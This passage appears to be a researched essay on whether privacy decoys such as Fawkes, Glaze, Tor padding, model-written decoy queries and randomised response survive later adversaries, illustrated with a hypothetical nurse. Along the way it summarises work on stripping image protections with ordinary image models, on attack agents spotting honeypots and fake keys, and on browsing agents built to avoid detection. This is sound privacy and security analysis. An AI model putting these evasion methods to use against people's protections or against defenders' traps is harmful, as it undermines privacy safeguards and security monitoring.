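The first two claims are hard to dispute. If the nurse edits an old post, the copy a data broker made last year doesn't change. Whether the third is true depends on the decoy. A better filter helps when the truth is still in the data, as in a search log that mixes real and false queries. But if the nurse writes that she grew up in Whitby, and nothing else she posts points to Hull, no future model can infer Hull from those posts. The decoy works until new data contradicts it, such as a school photo uploaded by a former classmate.

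Most tests of the third claim concern photographs, artwork or network traffic. The adversaries mostly use specialised software, and only a few recent tests involve language models.

### Photographs altered to fool face recognition

Fawkes and LowKey are tools that make tiny changes to a photo before its owner posts it. People see the same face, but a face-recognition system that collects the photo stores misleading features under the owner's name. When a security camera later takes an ordinary picture of the owner, the system should fail to match it. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021.

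Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. They altered all of one celebrity's "online" photos, tried to recognise that person in unaltered photos, and repeated this for 20 people. The tools worked against a model with no defence against the alterations, which failed to recognise protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everybody else.

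The researchers then tried two ways around the protection. First, they ran other people's photos through the publicly available tools and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered versions as the same face. The model then recognised protected people about as well as unprotected people. Second, they switched to another recognition model, trained without any knowledge of the tools.

| Tool | Released | Models it fooled | Models it did not fool |
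|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | The one it was designed against | All the others tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | The one it was designed against and several other standard ones | MagFace (March 2021), adapted CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard ones, including MagFace | Adapted CLIP (January 2021) |

The researchers adapted CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, to faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that a company can just wait for better models, but the dates only partly support this. MagFace is newer than the first Fawkes but a month older than the second, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The last two rows therefore show tools failing against models that their designers had not targeted, but not necessarily against later ones. In a separate experiment that tests time more directly, the researchers altered ordinary pictures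 to fool four leading image classifiers of 2015. The changes also fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

Upgrading Fawkes did not protect people who had used the old version. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted, but the error rate was 6% when half of a person's photos had been altered with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0. Even one unaltered photo greatly weakened the protection. A company can also use only photos posted before the first such tool existed. An adversary who suspects the nurse of planting decoys this year can likewise ignore this year's posts and read the honest ones from the three years before.

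A program trained on 25 people's photos also detected altered photos of 20 other people with 99.8% precision and recall. Its precision would be much lower in ordinary use. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered photos, the program wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the unaltered ones. If only one photo in 1,000 online were altered, about two out of three flagged photos would be unaltered. These errors would hardly matter to a company, which would only discard some unaltered photos. They would matter more if the police took an interest in people who try to evade recognition, as the researchers warn they might.

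Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that decoys can also harm people by leading them to share more, even when the decoys themselves don't stand out. Someone who trusts the tool may post photos they would never have posted otherwise, and will be worse off once it fails. A nurse makes the same mistake if she writes freely about her ward because she trusts a lie about her town to hide her.

The timing argument is strong for faces because they change slowly. A model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30, so a company that has defeated one tool can ignore all newer photos and tools. Jobs and addresses change more often. If the nurse moves to another hospital, an adversary who relies only on her old posts will have the wrong ward, but will still have the right birth year and home town.

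### Protective noise in artwork

Artists have similar tools to keep companies from training image models on their work. Glaze faintly alters a picture so that a model trained on it will not learn the artist's style, and Nightshade alters pictures to teach the model false associations. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledged that staying "future-proof" was an inherent challenge, and that people could still imitate a style using works collected before the tool's release.

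In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the available protection tools to make their own protected pictures, then trained a program on them to recognise the added noise. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms on unprotected ones. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed suppresses the picture's content, estimates the noise that remains, and subtracts it from the protected picture. This restores each picture, whereas a search company that subtracts expected decoys from a log recovers only totals.

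*Nightshade* (2023) offers two replies to the concern that companies could detect protected pictures. First, a filter must require little enough computation to run on billions of pictures. Second, a company that detects a protected picture will probably leave it out of training, which is what the artist wanted. Someone who uses decoy data may also be satisfied if a company discards their data. The second reply fails if the company can clean the picture and use it anyway.

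Removing the protection from pictures no longer requires a special program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in eight case studies and worked better than specialised attacks in the four where the researchers compared them. More capable models generally did better. The researchers also tried and failed to design noise that would survive this treatment. They report only the best of eight wordings for each case, which makes the attack look slightly stronger, though anyone can try eight wordings.

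A false birth year is an ordinary sentence, so it contains no noise for such models to remove.

### Dummy traffic on the Tor network

Tor hides which website someone is visiting, but an internet provider can still see the size, timing and direction of the encrypted traffic. To identify the site, an adversary visits many sites through Tor, records the traffic, and trains a program to recognise each one. One defence is padding, or sending dummy packets among the real ones. WTF-PAD, a design that interested Tor's developers, puts dummy packets in the gaps between bursts of traffic without delaying the real packets.

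Earlier attacks on the padding defense WTF-PAD had identified the right site less than 30% of the time. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) trained a neural network on padded traffic from 95 sites, with up to 1,000 recorded visits to each. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

| Defence | Extra data sent | Added delay | Best other attack | Deep Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
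| None | 0% | 0% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 69.0% | 90.7% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| BuFLO | 246% | 137% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 16.8% | 11.8% |

Some of the improvement came from having more data. The attack that scored 69.0% against WTF-PAD had scored 30% in its makers' own test of similar padding. The rest of the improvement came from the neural network, which found patterns that the padding had not disturbed. In a harder test that included 20,000 other sites, the network still detected 68% of visits to the sites of interest, with 96% precision.

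The defences that held up made traffic from different sites look alike, rather than only adding noise. BuFLO and Tamaraw make all traffic nearly uniform, with an overhead that Sirinam and Juarez considered impractical. Walkie-Talkie makes two sites produce the same traffic pattern, so an adversary who relies on that pattern has only a 50% chance of picking the right one. The attacking neural network's top two guesses included the right site 98.4% of the time, so it had evidently found the pair. When the user's software chose a decoy site at random on each visit instead of keeping fixed pairs, accuracy rose to 87.2%. This suggests that a decoy can survive later methods if the real and false versions look identical to the observer.

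It is still unsettled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) tested attacks run from the first server in the Tor route, using real users' traffic as the background. The best attack reached 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall when one visit in eleven was to a site of interest. If only one visit in 1,000 were to such a site, precision would fall to about 18%, assuming all the false alarms came from ordinary visits. The study did not test padding. *Local Order Matters* (2026) lists newer padding designs, including FRONT, RegulaTor, BRO and Palette. It also cites a review by Xiao and colleagues, which found that how much protection such designs appear to give depends on how researchers test them.

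Time can also work against the adversary because websites change. Sirinam and Juarez cite findings that an attack's accuracy drops significantly after 10 to 14 days. Somebody who stored a person's traffic in 2018 but did not record the websites at the time would struggle to train a program for it now, while somebody who kept both can try again with every new neural network.

### Decoys written by language models

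Defenders of decoys can reply that decoys have improved too. TrackMeNot picked words from news feeds, while a language model can easily generate plausible questions. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025) offers some support for this. In that paper, language models adapted their browsing to what was on the page, while scripts did not, and attacks trained on scripted browsing failed to generalize to real users.

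Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to the nurse's situation in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. They studied AI research assistants that run on a person's own computer and visit 70 to 140 sites to answer one question. The adversary, such as an internet provider, sees only the names of the sites and the timing of the visits, and uses a language model to guess the question. For each real question, the defence used a model to write decoy questions on related subjects and ran them at the same time. For a question about getting help for a depressed friend, a decoy might compare yoga and meditation for better sleep.

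One decoy lowered the score that a judging model gave the adversary's guesses from 0.415 to 0.190, and five lowered it only slightly further, to 0.175. On a separate measure of whether the guess captured the question's purpose, five decoys cut the score from 0.770 to 0.565, so the guesses still captured much of the purpose. The researchers also gave the decoys invented personalities that conflicted with the user's. Over a week of browsing, this reduced the median accuracy of guesses about work-related traits by 24% and about demographic traits by 8%, but had no effect on guesses about behaviour.

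These gains are real, but the researchers re-ran the same attack on the mixed traffic. An adversary who installed the tool and studied its decoys, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with altered photos, could plausibly do better. Visiting fewer sites worked about as well as adding decoys. When the assistant visited only 10% of the sites, the judge's score fell to 0.225 and the quality of the assistant's reports barely changed.

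Decoys did better in a test against a model-based filter, though the test did not involve personal data. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents in a team send fake messages to hide which agents were messaging which others. A language model asked to pick out the fakes scored 0.39 on F1, a measure combining precision and recall in which 1 is perfect, which was barely better than chance. A simpler filter that knew exactly how many messages were fake scored 0.53. Filtering made the adversary's reconstructed map of the team worse, because it discarded genuine messages too.

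The fakes fitted in because a model wrote each one from the sender's real work and the messages the recipient had already seen. For the nurse, an equally convincing decoy would have to draw on her real life, which would give away some of what she wanted to hide. Unlike LightShed, Cheung and colleagues' filter also had no collection of known fakes to learn from. Cheung and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

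#### False facts in chat histories

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, tested false facts against models that use a person's chatbot conversations to build a profile detailed enough for an AI agent to imitate that person. They invented 50 users with 50 conversations each. In one defence, a model added a message at the end of every conversation that stated false personal details as fact. In another, a model rewrote each message when the user sent it, to remove personal details and habits of style. The table shows the percentage of the users' characteristics that ended up in the profiles, for three ways of building them with GPT-5.4.

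| How the model built the profile | No defence | False facts added | Messages rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In three stages | 66.2% | 59.0% | 51.7% |
| Directly from the conversations | 63.6% | 58.8% | 51.7% |
| By analysing personality first | 55.2% | 52.6% | 48.3% |

Removing details worked better than adding false ones every time. This doesn't contradict IncogniText's results, because IncogniText replaced the true hints, while here the original conversations stayed in the record.

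The effect of the false facts also depended on the adversary's method. When the model built the profile directly, the false facts cut an agent's rate of correct answers about demographic details from 29.4% to 10.6%. When the model worked in three stages, the rate fell only from 32.6% to 30.0%. An adversary who had stored the conversations could switch from the first method to the second and recover most of what the false facts had hidden.

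#### The writer's own habits

Model-written decoys may also share a recognisable style. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) identified which of 15 language models was driving a simulated cyberattack with about 90% accuracy, partly from the names the agents gave and partly from their writing. Agents told to hide their identity still left identifying clues in their text. The researchers also cite Lugoloobi and colleagues, who used actions and timing to tell which of 14 models was controlling a web browser.

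An adversary that can tell one model from another can't necessarily tell a model from the nurse, but a tool that used one model for all its decoys would give the adversary a consistent pattern to look for. The tool could hide its automation to some extent. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent six popular browsing agents to purpose-built websites and found that all the open-source ones had features meant to avoid detection.

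### AI agents and planted decoys in computer networks

Computer security has a longer tradition of planting decoys for intruders. A honeypot is a fake server, and a canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Legitimate users have no reason to touch either, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether AI agents fall for decoys. In the first experiment, a small model had to steal records from a mock service that was accidentally leaking a real key. Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key. The agent ignored them, found the real key and took the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran each of the two decoy set-ups only once.

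The second experiment put the fake key where the real one had been. An even smaller model ran 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Records stolen | Agent caught using the fake key |
|---|---|---|
| Real key still leaking | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The decoy helped only with detection, since closing the leak accounted for all of the prevention. In a later trial, an agent doing legitimate work also took the fake key and lost its access. The models tested were small, and a stronger one might be less likely to take the key.

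Attack agents can spot decoys much more often when they are told what to look for. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests of an attack agent called Rouxii, which correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues for spotting them, and 19% of the time without them. Those instructions went further than a warning that decoys exist. Pasquini and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues, who let attack agents skip any machine they suspected of being a honeypot.

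Personal decoys are similar in two respects. First, Ghifiardi's agents skipped a false item placed beside the true one but took a false item that replaced it. Xiang and colleagues' profiling models similarly got past false facts added to honest conversations. Second, public decoy software, whether it imitates a server or searches the web, has telltale features that an adversary can include in an instruction.

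A honeypot's owner controls the server, gets an alarm when an intruder touches it, and can change the trap the next day. The nurse never learns whether anyone believed her false birth year, and she cannot change the copies other people hold. An intruder also has to try a doubtful key to find out whether it works, and may get caught doing so, while somebody profiling the nurse can give a doubtful fact little weight and carry on at no risk. Evidence from networks is therefore useful for learning what fools an agent, but it probably makes decoys look more effective than they would be in a personal profile.

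### When a decoy only has to last a while

The timing argument depends on three assumptions that defenders of decoys can question: that the information keeps its value, that somebody will go back to it, and that late discovery is nearly as bad as early discovery.

Some information expires. The nurse's bus route and ward may be out of date in three years, and a company may delete old records to save money or comply with the law. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' conclusion that decoys can never succeed applies to faces because faces hardly change, and it is weaker for facts that change more.

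Many adversaries don't bother to look for decoys in old records, but this gives people less protection when ordinary upgrades defeat the decoys anyway, as happened with face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered a company unwilling to use a more robust model because it is slightly less accurate for everyone else. They proposed running the accurate model first and using the robust one only when the first had low confidence, which meant running both on fewer than 2% of ordinary photos.

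Protection for a limited time may also be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that someone will reprocess the nurse's data with a method that defeats her decoys. The chance that they still work is then 64% after two years, 33% after five, 11% after ten and 0.1% after thirty. Two years may be all she needs to hide a temporary address from her ex-husband, but these odds are very poor if she is hiding a diagnosis that could affect her insurance for the rest of her life.

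Someone using a decoy can have the advantage if they act second. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a person who disguises their face in front of a camera does so after the system's designers have committed to a model, so they can adapt the disguise to the system. The nurse has no such advantage with her forum posts, because she writes them first and cannot know who will read them or what tools they will use.

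## Noise that does protect, and what it requires

Many decoys stop working once the adversary learns how a tool produces them. Some noise still protects people from an adversary who knows exactly how it works, stores the data for decades and then analyzes it with better models. It does so only under narrow conditions, which are easiest to see in a survey.

### A true answer three times in four

S. L. Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for questions that people might not answer honestly. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version with two coin flips. The person flips a coin in secret and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. On average, half of the answers are honest and half of the others happen to be true, so an answer is true three times in four.

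Suppose a survey asks the nurse whether she has ever taken medicine home from the ward, and she says "yes". People who have done this say "yes" 75% of the time, and people who haven't say it 25% of the time, so her answer triples the odds that she has. An interviewer who had put the chance at 50% now puts it at 75%. One who had put it at 1 in 20 now puts it at about 14%, so the "yes" is probably false.

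The hospital can still learn how common the practice is. If 30% of 10,000 nurses say "yes", the coins alone account for 25 percentage points. Doubling the remaining 5 gives an estimate of 10%.

The method doesn't need to be secret, and no future model can work out which answers came from the coins, because nothing in an answer shows how it was produced. Decoy searches are logged alongside the real ones, but here the random answer replaces the true one, so the hospital never receives it.

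### Asking the same question twice

The protection fails if the survey is repeated every month and the nurse flips new coins each time. Each "yes" triples the odds that the true answer is "yes", and each "no" divides them by three, so 15 "yes" and 5 "no" answers multiply the odds by 3¹⁰. The table starts from even odds and shows typical answers from someone whose true answer is "yes".

| Answers collected | Typical result | Odds that the true answer is "yes" |
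|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 yes | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 yes, 1 no | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 15 yes, 5 no | about 59,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 75 yes, 25 no | about 7 × 10²³ to 1 |

The remedy is to flip the coins once and give the same answer every time. Later reports then reveal nothing beyond the first, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Google built RAPPOR on this idea to collect statistics from Chrome users who had agreed to report them, for example on whether malicious software had changed their settings. A long list of fixed random answers can be unique to one browser and so identify it, as Canvas Defender's four fixed numbers did. RAPPOR therefore adds noise twice. The browser permanently stores one noisy answer, then adds new noise to it in each report. With the settings from one of the researchers' tests, a single report on a yes-or-no question changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.4. Someone who collects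 reports indefinitely will eventually learn the stored answer, which changes the odds by a factor of 3.

This works only if the true answer stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks people every day for their age in days. Because the answer changes daily, the browser flips new coins each time, and the answers together reveal the person's birthday.

### Differential privacy

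Erlingsson and colleagues prove that RAPPOR satisfies differential privacy, a definition that Dwork and colleagues introduced. A procedure that adds random noise is differentially private if changing a person's true answer from *a* to *b* never changes the probability of any output by more than a fixed factor:

P(output if the truth is *a*) ≤ e^ε × P(output if the truth is *b*)

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect better. In the coin survey the factor is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Researchers have used values from 0.01 to 10, which give very different levels of protection. The last column of the table shows how far one output can raise an adversary's suspicion from a starting level of 1 in 1,000.

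| ε | Largest change in the odds | Suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 3 times | 0.3% |
| 5 | 148 times | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 96% |

The limit holds whatever the adversary already knows and whatever method they use later, even if they try to filter out the noise or adapt after publication, as the sceptics fear. But it limits only what the person's own randomised report reveals. If the survey finds that nearly every nurse on her ward takes medicine home, people will suspect her whether or not she took part.

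A rule of always lying fails this test at every value of ε. IncogniText, the program that plants false hints in posts, never picks the true value, so anyone who knows this can rule out the value it shows. A variant that could also pick the true value, which its makers left for future work, would be a form of randomised response.

### Why forum posts fall outside the guarantee

Randomised response needs a list of possible answers and somebody who wants only totals, and a forum post has neither. Suppose the nurse writes that the ginnel behind her ward floods whenever it rains. To protect her as well as the coin survey would, a program would have to make a taxi driver in Cardiff at least a third as likely as she is to produce the same post. Readers could then learn almost nothing from the post about the ginnel or about her.

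She could randomise a few listed facts, such as her age band and region, but the protection weakens as she adds more. If she flips a separate coin for each of ten yes-or-no facts, her answers can shift the odds between two candidates by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. That is about 16 of the 23 bits an adversary needs to single her out in a city of 8 million. Randomising these answers also doesn't hide other details, such as the cello, the bus and whatever a former classmate writes about her.

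Lermen and colleagues warn that older frameworks do not account for attacks by language models. They write that differential privacy and *k*-anonymity both assume an attacker who uses direct matching or statistical queries. The criticism is fair for *k*-anonymity, which requires each record in a database to share its listed traits with at least *k* − 1 others and fails when the attacker uses traits that nobody listed. The criticism is less fair for differential privacy, which makes no assumption about the attacker's method, though writing anything useful under differential privacy's rules is difficult.

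### Looking the same instead of looking random

People can also protect themselves by becoming hard to tell apart. Tor Browser takes this approach to browser fingerprinting. According to the Tor Project's design document, all users should report the same time zone, and a site that tries to read a canvas image gets a plain white one unless the user allows access. New windows open at widths in multiples of 200 pixels and heights in multiples of 100, up to 1,000 each, which allows at most 50 sizes.

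Laperdrix (2019), in *Browser Fingerprinting*, describes Tor Browser's aim as giving every user the same fingerprint. The Tor Project's more recent help page, *How Tor Browser protects you against browser fingerprinting*, calls that practically impossible and says the browser aims to sort users into a small number of "buckets" instead. Every computer or phone appears as one of four systems, such as Windows 10 or Android 10. Users cannot pick which, because the choice would itself distinguish them. *Double-Edged Shield* (2025) warns that ad blocker users can similarly become easier to recognise by choosing their own lists of trackers to block.

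Tor Browser does not hide that someone is using it. According to its design document, most of its defences make its users look different from ordinary Firefox users. The defences can still be worthwhile because so many people share the same differences. Laperdrix's post repeats the familiar warning about extensions that make a browser report Windows in one place and Linux in another. A reader commented that Tor Browser on Linux did this too. The reply was that every Linux user of Tor Browser did it, so none of them stood out from the others.

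The Tor Project prefers making users look alike to adding noise, and its reasons apply to decoys too. A determined site can ignore a randomised value, model the noise or average it out. Noise is also hard to evaluate, while anyone can count how many users share a fingerprint. And it is hard for a browser to convincingly imitate randomly chosen hardware.

Most browser makers have nevertheless chosen noise for features such as the canvas. According to *SoK*, noise breaks fewer websites than making all browsers look the same, but it only makes each person harder to recognize over time. Brave uses different noise for each site and replaces it after each session. In *Beyond cookies browser fingerprinting in 2025*, shivankaul (2025) compares this to a butterfly zigzagging to avoid capture.

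Brave's method resembles the repeated survey, but a site can average out the noise across sessions only if it already knows that the visits came from the same browser, which is what it is trying to find out. A search company can already link the visits of a logged-in customer. Noise can also give a browser away. The engineer Tom Ritter wrote on Mozilla's bug tracker that fingerprinting scripts detect and ignore the noise from Brave and Safari. He knew of none that had defeated Firefox's noise, but expected that a determined adversary could.

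### What effective noise costs

RAPPOR's users lose nothing from the noise, but the company collecting the statistics needs many more reports. At ε = ln 3, Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that detecting a setting shared by 1% of people takes about a million reports, and detecting one shared by 0.1% takes 100 million. A company with that many customers can collect enough reports to make up for the noise, but one person hiding a search history has no comparable way to do so.

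*Incognito* (Masood, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that estimates the risk of each search or app review from how unusual a person's sequence of entries is, how often they repeat themselves and whether they mention names or places. When the estimated risk exceeds 75%, the method replaces the entry with a similar but less risky one. The user bears the resulting loss of usefulness, which the researchers define as 1 minus a score for how similar the two entries are in meaning.

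According to the paper's abstract, risk can fall to 0% at an average loss of 64.3%. But in the results section, the average risk after replacement was 30% to 40%, and only some entries reached 0%. The 64.3% describes half of the altered app reviews, so it looks like a median rather than an average. It also comes from the version without the extra noise that the researchers added to counter an adversary who knows the method. With that noise, the figure rose to 90% for app reviews and stayed between 58% and 63% for searches.

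Five of the paper's eleven examples reached 0% risk without the extra noise, but none did with it, and the risks then ranged from 25% to 75%. So no example has both zero risk and protection against an informed adversary.

Even the risk estimates of 0% are doubtful, because they come from the model itself and nobody tried to identify the users from the altered data. In one example, the method replaced "stomach cancer signs" with a search for testicular cancer and cut the estimated risk from 98% to 0%. An insurer would worry about either search, and the person would have received the wrong medical information. TrackMeNot, by contrast, gives users the results they wanted but leaves the real search in the log.

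### Posting less, or from separate accounts

Researchers who study re-identification mostly recommend revealing less. In a plain-language summary of his study with colleagues, Simon Lermen suggests that people ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because if so, a language model probably can too. Joshua Swanson, who also worked on the study, told wjamesau in *Warning* that people should use new accounts for truly sensitive questions and consider never posting what they don't want the world to know.

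Leaving out the ward protects the nurse as much as telling four lies, and using separate accounts can protect her just as well without deleting anything. If she discusses the cello and the film club from one account, that account reveals 17 bits of information, which narrows the search to about 60 people in her city. If she mentions the ward and the bus only from another, that account reveals 20 bits, which narrows it to about eight, so neither account alone is enough to name her.

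Separate accounts stay separate only while nobody connects them. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves, their attack reconnected a third of the users at 99% precision, choosing from 10,000 candidates. That is a hard test of separation, because each person probably kept writing about the same things. The attack linked two accounts more often when they had more films in common. An account for one sensitive question should therefore be much safer than a second account used for years.

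One shared detail can be enough for a determined person to find someone. A woman told wjamesau about a friend who was hiding from an abusive husband and used the virtual world *Second Life* to meet people. The friend once mentioned on Facebook that she played a particular online game, and her husband worked out her username and began stalking her there.

People who post less lose some of the value of online communities. Lermen and colleagues write that the data their attack uses is what makes those communities worthwhile. A nurse who wants advice about night shifts on a children's ward has to mention them. Decoys appeal to people partly because they seem to let them keep posting as usual, but her posts would still mention the ward. Using a new account for that one question would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

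### Four tests for a decoy scheme

Anyone considering a decoy scheme can ask four questions:

1. How many people use it, among those the adversary can see?
2. Can the adversary tell a decoy from a real item?
3. Does the noise survive repetition?
4. Which adversary is it meant to stop?

TrackMeNot makes a good test case. Suppose the nurse installs it after years of searching while logged in to her account.

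TrackMeNot probably has few users, and the number of searches they send reveals that they use it. This matters little to a user who is logged in under her own name, because the search engine already knows who she is.

The tool does poorly at hiding which searches are real, because the company can compare the new searches with her old ones. The company is likely to fail to recognize her real searches only when they are on subjects that are new to her.

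**Repetition.** TrackMeNot keeps choosing new decoys, so a user's lasting interests become clearer as her search log grows, just as a survey respondent who flips new coins every month to randomize her answer gradually reveals the true one. A better design might pick one false interest for each real one and search for both equally often for as long as she uses the tool. If it paired her real interest in the cello with fly-fishing, the search company could watch for ten years and still not know which she cared about. But cello searches from before she installed the tool would reveal the real interest, so the design would suit only a new account.

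Whether decoy searches protect someone depends on who she is hiding from. TrackMeNot may spoil an advertising profile, as the Seznam experiment suggests, but it won't hide a sensitive search from an investigator who has her search log. It does nothing against an ex-husband who reads her forum posts, because he never sees her searches.
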